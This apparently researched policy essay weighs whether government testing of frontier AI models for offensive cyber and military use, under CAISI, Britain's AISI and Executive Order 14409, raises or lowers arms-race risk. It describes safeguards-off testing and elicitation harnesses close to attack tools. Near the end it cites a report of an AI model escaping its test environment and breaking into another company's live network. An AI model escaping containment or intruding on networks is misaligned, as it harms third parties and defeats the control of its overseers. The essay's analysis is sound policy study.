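# Does government testing of frontier AI models for military and offensive use raise or lower the risk of an arms race?

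## Who tests frontier models for offensive use, and what arms-race risk means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build them to write, program and reason, and some of those skills carry over to attack. A model that can find a flaw in a program for a developer to fix can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. Since 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom have had public bodies that test how far these skills carry over. Government evaluation means testing of a model by or for a state body, before or after release, to learn what it can do. The tests discussed here measure offensive capability, which is a model's ability to help attack networks, people or military targets, either on its own or when used by people.

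People disagree about how this testing affects relations between rival states, especially the United States and China. Some think a government that knows what the models can do is less likely to panic, can warn its defenders in time, and has something specific to negotiate about. Others think the same knowledge helps states decide what to build and alarms everyone watching. Much of the disagreement depends on practical details, such as who runs the tests and who sees the results.

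### One test, step by step

To test a model, evaluators first need access to it. The developer gives them a connection to the model, often before its public release, or sets it up in a classified environment. Evaluators don't need permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. This is why American officials can test many Chinese models.

A released model refuses many requests for attack code, and separate filters block more of them. Testing with these safeguards in place shows how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or for a state that had stolen the model. So developers often give evaluators a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, for what is known as safeguards-off testing.

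Then the evaluators try to get the model's best performance. Answering a single question in a chat window shows little of what a model could do in an attack, so they connect it to a command line and hacking tools, write instructions that suit it, and give it plenty of computing power. This is called elicitation, and it can change the result substantially, even through repeated attempts alone. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but one who gets a single try before an alarm goes off has only a 5% chance.

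The simplest cyber tasks are puzzles in which the model must find a flaw in a program, exploit it, and recover a hidden string as proof. A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to get into one machine, find passwords there, and move through other machines to a goal set by the evaluators, who record how far it gets. Biological and chemical tests cannot work this way, because a successful run could produce a real pathogen. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as questions that practising scientists find hard, or trials that compare people working with the model to people working without it.

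A score such as 14 out of 30 tasks means little to a minister until someone compares it with human performance. Evaluators therefore time skilled professionals on the same tasks, or ask them how long the work would take. The comparison shows whether a model can do in an hour work that takes a specialist a week, or only work that any student can do.

The last step is the report, which is the step a rival state can see, or can notice is missing. A government can publish the result, give it only to the developer, classify it, or publish its conclusion without the evidence. On 2 December 2026, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the matter with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name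 the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

### The American civilian tester

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its core work of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

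On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all the leading American developers were taking part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release, and the agreements allow for work in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government that CAISI convenes.

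NIST said the agreements were meant to drive voluntary improvements in the products and give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Officials thus use the tests to compare American models with foreign ones as well as to find dangers at home. In September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which CAISI concluded that the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

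CAISI is a weak institution for so large a job. It has no permanent basis in law. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI lacks the technical staff and computing power of the big companies. Its budget is $10 million a year, and it has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the post within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The unit has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president now wants officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most sources use the older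 name.

CAISI has also largely stopped publishing. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, including the expectation that testing would continue internally. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd argued that publication helps American researchers and shows how Chinese models compare with American ones, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In at least one exception to the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment in July of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One case is weak evidence, but it would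 fit a practice of publishing findings about Chinese models while withholding those about American ones.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic alarmed governments and banks by announcing a model with unusual hacking ability. Summaries of the order tend to be imprecise, so it is worth reading the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

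Section 2 is about defence. Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritise protecting military and civilian government networks. The Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also had to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches.

Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets that threshold after consulting other officials. It matters to a foreign reader that the paragraph concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that is strong in biology but weak at hacking would fall below the threshold. It also matters that the NSA, whose director makes the decision, both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

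Paragraph (b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". And they can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days precede release to these partners, although news reports often describe them as a window before public release. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it.

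Under paragraph (c), none of this can be read as allowing the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. An earlier draft, which the president withdrew hours before a signing ceremony in May, had no such clause and gave the government 90 days, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Another Just Security article argues that the clause changed little in law, because a licensing scheme would have needed a statute that the order does not invoke.

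In practice the distinction is less clear. Later in June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He and the lawyers can both be right, because paragraph (c) limits what section 3 authorises but leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged.

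The order does not use the word "offensive", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the review window is meant to give time to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications. The briefing also notes that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find much. It warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems gives foreign spies another target. The United States is expanding its own military and intelligence use of these models while it tests them. A companion directive issued three days after the order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

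### The framework of August 2026, and what has changed since

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), then declined to publish it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended briefings.

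According to the account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, only a limited number of employees may access the model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their release form, because an early version might behave differently from the public one. Two weeks into August, the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in the tests, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

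The framework excludes open models. Several leading Chinese developers release their models openly, so this leaves out most of what an outsider might expect a national security test to cover. An expert quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that restrictions on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately. The US government also examines Chinese models outside the framework, as CAISI's work on DeepSeek and Kimi shows.

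The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026). One question Conner said no outsider could answer was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The visible changes since August have been outside the framework itself, and most of them concern companies checking themselves. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to monitor those controls, and outside audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting in early December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and an independent board is to meet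 by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A presidential task force has also taken up standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would instead require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. The reviews would last 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and would cover cyber threats and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill has gone to committee. If it passed, an intelligence agency would hold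 something close to the licensing power that paragraph (c) disclaims.

### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and, like CAISI, needs companies' consent to see closed models before release. It is otherwise far stronger than CAISI. AP puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts AISI's central place in the British government with how easily the White House pushed CAISI aside. The United States builds most of the leading models but has the smaller civilian tester, and some of the best public knowledge of American models may come from AISI.

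China has no exact counterpart to either. In February 2025 a group of universities and state-backed institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, began to present itself abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing bodies rather than an agency with its own evaluators. Some of its members test for offensive use. The Shanghai laboratory published results in 2025 on how far Chinese and foreign models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Since 2023, developers of many public chatbots have also had to submit a security assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, but that assessment largely concerns forbidden content.

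Foreign analysts know very little about what the Chinese military or the Ministry of State Security measures in its own tests. Both governments have to guess at what the other is testing, but Beijing has more information because it can read an American executive order that names the NSA and a classified benchmark, while Washington has only a few laboratory reports.

### What the tests cover

Cyber operations dominate this testing. The order's benchmark covers nothing else, and they are the easiest field to test because a simulated break-in either works or fails. Biological and chemical weapons come next in the published work. TRAINS's remit has included nuclear and radiological questions since its founding in 2024, but detailed results on these would almost certainly be secret.

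The public knows least about tests of battlefield planning and targeting. The founding announcement for TRAINS listed conventional military capabilities among its subjects. Memorandum 11 also requires that the AI systems national security agencies adopt be reliable and controllable, which would be hard to establish without tests. Little about the methods or results is public, but that would be likely even if testing were extensive, because the agreements with developers allow classified testing and armies rarely publish the performance of their planning tools. Most of the evidence on either side of the dispute therefore concerns cyber tests, and it may apply poorly to other kinds of testing.

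### The security dilemma and three kinds of risk

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. It requires no ill will on either side. One state strengthens its forces because it is afraid. Its neighbour sees the build-up but can't be sure of the motive, so it prepares in case the forces are meant for attack. The first state then takes those preparations as proof that it was right to be afraid.

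Government evaluation can set off the same sequence. Suppose the NSA measures how well a new model breaks into power-grid software, purely so that utilities can patch it. The measurement would look much the same if the purpose were to choose a weapon, and an analyst in Beijing has more to lose by wrongly trusting the NSA than by wrongly suspecting it.

Much of the argument about testing is confused because people use "arms race" to mean different things. Arms-race risk here covers three outcomes.

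- **Faster build-up.** Rivals spend more on military AI, or put it into service sooner, than they otherwise would.
- **Less safety.** Developers or armed forces cut back on testing and controls in order to keep pace. The harm can then come with no enemy involved, through an accident, a theft, or a system that its operators fail to control.
- **A greater chance of war.** A state attacks because it fears falling behind for good, because it overrates its own advantage, or because an intrusion into a network provokes a response that neither side planned.

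Arms build-up and the risk of war often rise together, but they don't have to. When the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on submarines, they expanded their arsenals at great expense. On the usual reading, this also made a surprise attack less tempting, since neither could hope to destroy all of the other's submarines at once. The risk of war can also rise while build-up slows, because a state that learns it cannot catch up may stop trying to build faster and start to consider sabotage.

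American policy of June 2026 could have similarly mixed effects. A 30-day review improves safety by giving evaluators time to find dangers before a model spreads, but a company may shorten its own tests to make up for the lost month. The clearinghouse should make cyberattacks less rewarding, and perhaps less tempting, if patches arrive before the attackers do. Memorandum 11 gives defence and intelligence staff the strongest models, which is a build-up by any definition. Someone concerned mainly with war and someone concerned mainly with safety could agree on all these effects and still disagree about whether the policy was good.

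## The case that government testing lowers the risk

Most defenders of government testing want the United States to be harder to attack and less prone to panic, and several also want it to stay ahead of China. Few are trying to prevent an arms race, so the defenders' arguments suggest that testing lowers the risk of one only if we also assume that a safer and better-informed government will behave more calmly towards its rivals. That assumption is more plausible for some of the arguments than for others.

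Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this case in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. They wanted governments to go beyond checking commercial products and study what hostile states could do with the most advanced models. They proposed that a small coalition, starting with the United States and Britain, do the sensitive work of evaluating threats and developing countermeasures. A wider group, which could include China, would discuss safety and control the supply of computing hardware.

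The argument became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability led to Executive Order 14409. A month later, Rosen and Covino made ten proposals in *After Mythos*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They wanted intelligence agencies to track Chinese models, a federal hub to pass warnings to defenders, and CAISI to test models that companies use only internally. They also wanted Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget.

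### Ignorance and worst-case planning

Officials have to set budgets and military plans whether or not they know what the models can do. Proponents argue that without tests, officials will assume the worst, as American officials did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and that testing lets them plan from measured capabilities instead.

Writing about the June order in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see", and that national security officials tend to see risk everywhere because they lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, made a similar point in NIST's May announcement, calling independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications".

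Tests of American models can also help estimate what Chinese models can do. If the best American model cannot do something, and Chinese models are behind, then China probably can't do it yet either. This inference depends on an accurate estimate of the gap, which Rosen and Covino put at seven to eight months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that by most assessments China either already matches the new models' cyber capabilities or will do so in slightly less than a year.

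The argument that testing lowers the risk has a weak premise, which is that ignorance leads to overreaction. Testing reduces the build-up of a government that would otherwise have built, but increases that of a government that would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose a crash military programme costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 50 if the rival turns out to have a dangerous capability. A government that puts the chance of this at 30% expects to lose 15 by doing nothing, so without a test it builds. With a perfectly reliable test, it would build only in the 30% of cases where the danger is real. A government that puts the chance at 10% expects to lose only 5, so without a test it does nothing. With the test, it would build in the 10% of cases where the danger is real.

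Zelikow and colleagues thought the United States was closer to the second case. They called the common belief in a large American lead "too complacent". Mythos also made officials more worried about AI. The remaining argument is that an informed government is more likely to spend when it has a reason to, which is useful but doesn't guarantee a smaller build-up.

The Hoover essay also accepts a drawback that makes the argument harder to apply to the rival. To learn what an enemy might build, evaluators may need models "designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The essay compares this to vaccine research, in which scientists must sometimes work with dangerous pathogens. An analyst in Beijing who heard of such a model would have good reason to plan for the worst case.

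### Time for defenders

Whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a period when few others can find the same flaws. If defenders get it first, they can use that time to patch them. Ferren describes the June order as an attempt to create this "window of opportunity".

For the plan to work, defenders have to find and fix most of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. If they do, cyber weapons lose some of their value, and states have less reason to stockpile them. Patches to widely used software would also protect its users in China, so this is one of the few ways American testing could make both sides safer.

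CSIS supports the 30-day review because it considers 30 days long enough to look for especially dangerous capabilities and short enough to preserve a new model's commercial value. It wants a "high bar" for any further delay. Google's philanthropic arm funded the CSIS report, and Google has a stake in keeping reviews short because it is one of the developers under review. The time available for patching is longer than the review, because it lasts until rivals have comparable models.

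CSIS recommends that the government keep none of the software flaws it discovers during these reviews, since Chinese models may find them within months anyway. This recommendation matters more for arms-race risk than the length of the review, because intelligence agencies have sometimes kept zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, to break into foreign systems. The review would reduce the stock of usable attacks if the NSA followed this advice, but would otherwise give the agency an early look at new ways to break into foreign networks. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening because the framework is secret.

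Ferren doubts that defenders can use the time well. He writes that finding flaws is often easier than patching them consistently, which remains an unsolved problem, especially for volunteer-run software, school districts and water plants. Many of these are more exposed to basic security failures than to flaws an AI model might discover, and China's best hackers already find such networks easy to enter. Defenders may also have less time than expected, since researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight models. Jam Kraprayoon, another IAPS researcher, adds in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that hospitals with small security teams need tools and skilled staff as well as access to a model.

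It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from government testing. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through its own programme, Project Glasswing, before the order existed. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that private companies should not decide who gets to prepare, and that the government must know about dangers "independently and in time to act". Scale AI develops evaluations and so has an interest in more of them, but the point is reasonable, because a company choosing who gets early access may overlook organisations such as water plants.

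The argument is strongest for large software makers and well-staffed networks, and weakest for the small utilities that a hostile state can already reach.

### Fewer sudden discoveries

According to CSIS, a model's overall ability rises fairly predictably with computing power, data and size, but its individual skills improve unevenly, and there is no agreed way to predict which will jump. This may be why Mythos was so much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. CSIS proposes testing each new frontier model for marked improvement in 10 to 15 dangerous skills, and for about as many kinds of behaviour that suggest people could lose control of it.

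The reaction to Mythos shows what such testing is meant to prevent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Federal agencies rushed to get access to the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do. Lawfare, a journal of national security law, warned that more episodes like this could provoke "counterproductive political reactions". *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the situation "fundamentally an information problem" and asked for the government to get early access to the companies' own evaluation results.

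Rosen and Covino propose a more specific remedy. Intelligence officials and CAISI would agree on measurable signs that a dangerous capability is close, and choose a response to each sign in advance. Choosing responses before anyone is frightened should make them less impulsive, though not always less provocative. Of the memo's two example responses, more investment in automated defence threatens nobody, but stronger export controls are aimed at China.

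The record so far is discouraging. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic from 2024, but Mythos still caught the US government unprepared. Abrupt decisions continued after the June order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the export-control shutdown of Anthropic's models later that month lasted nineteen days. According to Lawfare, the trigger was a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models.

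A defender of testing can fairly reply that the order was only days old and CAISI was badly underfunded, but then the argument supports a testing body that the United States does not yet have. Even a better body could miss a lot, since Rosen and Covino say existing agreements appear to cover only models meant for public release, while companies often use their strongest models internally first. And if only the US government receives a warning, the Chinese government can still be taken by surprise.

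### Grounds for holding a model back

A government that wants to delay a release needs a reason that the company and Congress will accept, and a test result can provide one. Zelikow and colleagues argued that governments need continuing access to advanced models to judge "when and whether to take extraordinary measures to secure them". In the IAPS response to the order, Theo Bearman asked for clear expectations about what companies must do with the findings before passing a model on. If developers hold back the most dangerous models, or release them only with stronger safeguards, offensive tools should spread more slowly to criminals and weaker states.

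Some evidence suggests that testing finds problems that developers take seriously. Transformer notes that the technical documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British AISI. They list none from CAISI, which could mean that CAISI found none or that its findings stayed private.

However, slowing the spread of a tool does not necessarily slow a race between the two leading states. A delayed American release does not stop Chinese developers from training their own models, and the American government can keep using the model during the delay. Beijing may see a restriction meant to keep hackers away from a model as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The August framework also leaves out open models, which are the hardest to control after release.

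Competition with China also discourages the government from acting on bad results. Ferren attributes the withdrawal of the May draft to concerns that a longer review would hurt American companies in their competition with China. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. So the closer the race seems, the less willing officials will be to delay a model, even though a delay might protect safety most at that point.

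### Something to put in an agreement

Two governments cannot agree to limit a model's offensive capability unless they can say what counts as too much. A promise not to release models with "advanced cyber capabilities" would mean little if each side chose its own tests. On this view, testing bodies are developing the tests that any later agreement would need.

Zelikow and colleagues come closest to making this case. They write that past arms control succeeded when the two sides partly understood each other's strategic needs and had shared ideas about whether verification was practical. They do not treat the nuclear precedent as encouraging. The Americans and Soviets took eighteen years to reach their first agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and did so only after the worst of the confrontation had passed. Rosen and Covino call evaluations "the foundation for any pre-deployment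 governance scheme", but they mean governance of American companies.

The 1963 treaty also shows that the premise is too strong. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states had some means of detecting, but it did not limit how powerful a weapon could be. An AI agreement could likewise limit the computing power used to train a model without measuring what the model could do. CSIS already proposes computing power as the trigger for American reviews because it roughly tracks how sophisticated a model is. This measure is crude because a small model trained mainly for hacking might stay under the limit. Capability tests would make an agreement more precise, but governments could start without them.

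Governments can also use measurements for purposes other than reaching agreements. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington says policymakers need to know how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones and what this means for export controls. A government that learns it has a large lead may decide to protect it rather than bargain it away. A classified American benchmark also cannot serve as a common standard unless the United States shares at least part of it or the rivals test together.

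### Who learns the results

The main objection to this case is that classified test results inform only one government, so they don't reassure anyone else. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that the order leaves the most important judgments about AI to an intelligence agency, requires no public summary for Congress, and gives researchers no way to see how consistently officials apply the threshold. She contrasts this with drugs and cars, for which the government publishes at least some of its criteria or records. She also expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. If she is right about America's allies, China is unlikely to trust the NSA more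 than they do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with "no outside validation" to catch its errors. The memo proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the technical assessment and leave the final decision to the NSA. This could well make the results more accurate, but it would not reassure Beijing, because these centres work for the Department of Defense and their reports would be classified.

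Defenders of secrecy reply that openness would help attackers. Hickok herself accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also concedes that officials should withhold details useful for an attack, but argues that a hidden process cannot build trust. Publishing detailed scores could also show a thief which model was most worth stealing.

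A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start. He says this could be valuable for both offensive and defensive cyber work and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". This is a coherent defence of secrecy, but it undermines the claim that testing calms rivals, because it gives them good reason to be suspicious.

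De Mooy sensibly suggests that officials could publish the threshold that triggers a review but withhold the test tasks. The American government has long done this with export controls, publishing the technical thresholds at which they apply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A foreign government would still have to take the test results on trust, but it would at least know what the United States considered dangerous.

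Little of the domestic dispute concerns what foreign governments learn about the testing. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials behind the pause in CAISI's reports, according to the Hindustan Times article, while OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's role. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework, and the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said these revealed the framework only "very partly". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. The critics of the framework's secrecy worry about favouritism and accountability. Confidential briefings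 for Congress might satisfy some of them while leaving foreign governments no better informed.

### What this view predicts

If testing lowers the risk, new models as capable as Mythos should lead to fewer emergency meetings and sudden shutdowns than Mythos did, because officials should already know roughly what to expect. CBS News reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios the government's review of the company's Astra model was "productive". His comment is mildly encouraging, but he has an incentive to speak well of the government.

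If government testing lowers the risk of an arms race, money and effort should move towards defence after an alarming result. Software makers should receive the flaws found in reviews and patch them before attackers use them, and intelligence agencies should not keep any of those flaws secret for their own use. Delays to a model's release should follow from specific findings and end when the developer has fixed the problem. A rise in offensive cyber spending soon after an alarming result would be evidence against this view, but not decisive evidence, since the spending might have been planned already.

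The hardest prediction to meet is that American and Chinese officials will begin to use test results in their talks, or at least discuss which capabilities both sides consider dangerous. If several years of testing improve American defences but neither of these happens, testing will have made the United States safer without doing much to calm China.

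## The case that government testing raises the risk

Critics of government testing accept that it produces useful knowledge but worry about who uses it. The same evaluation that helps a utility decide what to patch can help a military cyber unit decide what to attack. The case draws on critics of military AI, scholars of arms races, lawyers and reporters, most of whom were writing about something slightly different. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the case than for others.

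### Tests as demonstrations

Armed forces are more willing to buy a weapon once they have seen it work, and testing a model with its safeguards off comes close to demonstrating it as a weapon. A buyer can learn from the results how far the model got into a network, how long it took, and how much specialist labour it could replace.

The history of Mythos fits this account. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was testing the model by May 2026. On 14 May Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called the change "revolutionary warfare" and said the United States had a strategic advantage because American companies led the field, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*. In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it, according to The Decoder's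 *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

If that is right, the model went from announcement to offensive use in about two months. But the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed the offensive use. The order of events is also weak evidence about the cause. Anthropic had already said the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wide release, which probably gave an agency that breaks into networks enough reason to want it.

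The NSA does little to separate testing AI models from buying them. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The talks he described were meant to carry out the White House's testing directive, but the agency also wanted to acquire the best systems faster, according to ExecutiveGov (*Tim Kosiba*). Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

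The main reply is that companies test their models anyway. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had judged Mythos dangerous and limited it to about 40 organisations. Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser with the model's help, and about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). A military buyer could have learned from these results how useful the model was, without any government test.

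Under the June order, officials see a covered model up to 30 days before the developer's other partners do. If the developer would have announced the same capability anyway, the test gives the military buyer roughly an extra month. The extra time matters little for a purchase that takes years, but it matters more for a hacking unit that can start using a model as soon as it has permission.

A government can also learn things that a company can't. Anthropic's partners can test a model against a browser, but they don't know what equipment a foreign army uses in its networks. An intelligence agency may know, and a classified test against a copy of that equipment could reveal a capability that would otherwise stay unknown.

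Rivals test too, so China would not stop testing just because the United States did. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open models less than a year behind the frontier, so any government has models to test. This is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but each government can give the same reason for continuing, which sustains a security dilemma.

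### From the battlefield to the laboratory

Some evidence on demonstrations comes from war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether wars other than those between great powers make a great-power war more likely as AI improves. One route it examines is the use of smaller wars as proving grounds for military AI.

Their argument has two steps, which they say "are not equally secure". The first is that fighting speeds up the development and spread of AI weapons. In Ukraine, a system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has also cut development cycles from years to months. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now trade battlefield lessons and help each other obtain parts. The second step is that this progress makes great powers arm faster against each other, which makes war between them more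 likely. Other armies did move money into autonomous systems after seeing what drones could do in Ukraine.

Kempkey and colleagues consider the evidence for the first step strong, but say the direction and size of the second step's effect are disputed. Cheap drones may favour the defender, which would make attack less tempting. Citing the analyst Paul Scharre, they say military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in recognised arms races. Arms races do not reliably end in war, though they are more dangerous between existing rivals such as the United States and China. They conclude that faster competition is likely, but that any resulting rise in the chance of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

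The first step is weaker for laboratory tests than for combat. Kempkey and colleagues stress that combat refines weapons under conditions "no test range can reproduce", including an enemy who adapts. A rival can also watch footage of a drone strike and examine the wreckage, but it has no such evidence from a classified benchmark. A secret test therefore creates demand mainly in the government that ran it, and a rival learns of it through leaks, speeches and guesswork.

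Cyber tests are closer to real use than most others. A drone that hits its target on a range may fail against jamming, but an exploit that works on a program in the laboratory will often work on the same program elsewhere until someone patches it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes how an AI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's live network. The reasoning about battle therefore applies fairly well to cyber tests but poorly to tests of targeting or planning. The second step of the argument is no better supported than before, and a rival has less to react to, unless secrecy leads it to imagine something worse.

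### What elicitation leaves behind

Evaluators have to build something close to the attack tool they are worried about to get a model's best performance. Much of their work goes into the harness, the software that connects the model to its hacking tools, which they adjust until the results stop improving. Booz Allen argues that the risk increasingly lies in the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, which would mean that a thorough evaluator ends up building much of a working weapon.

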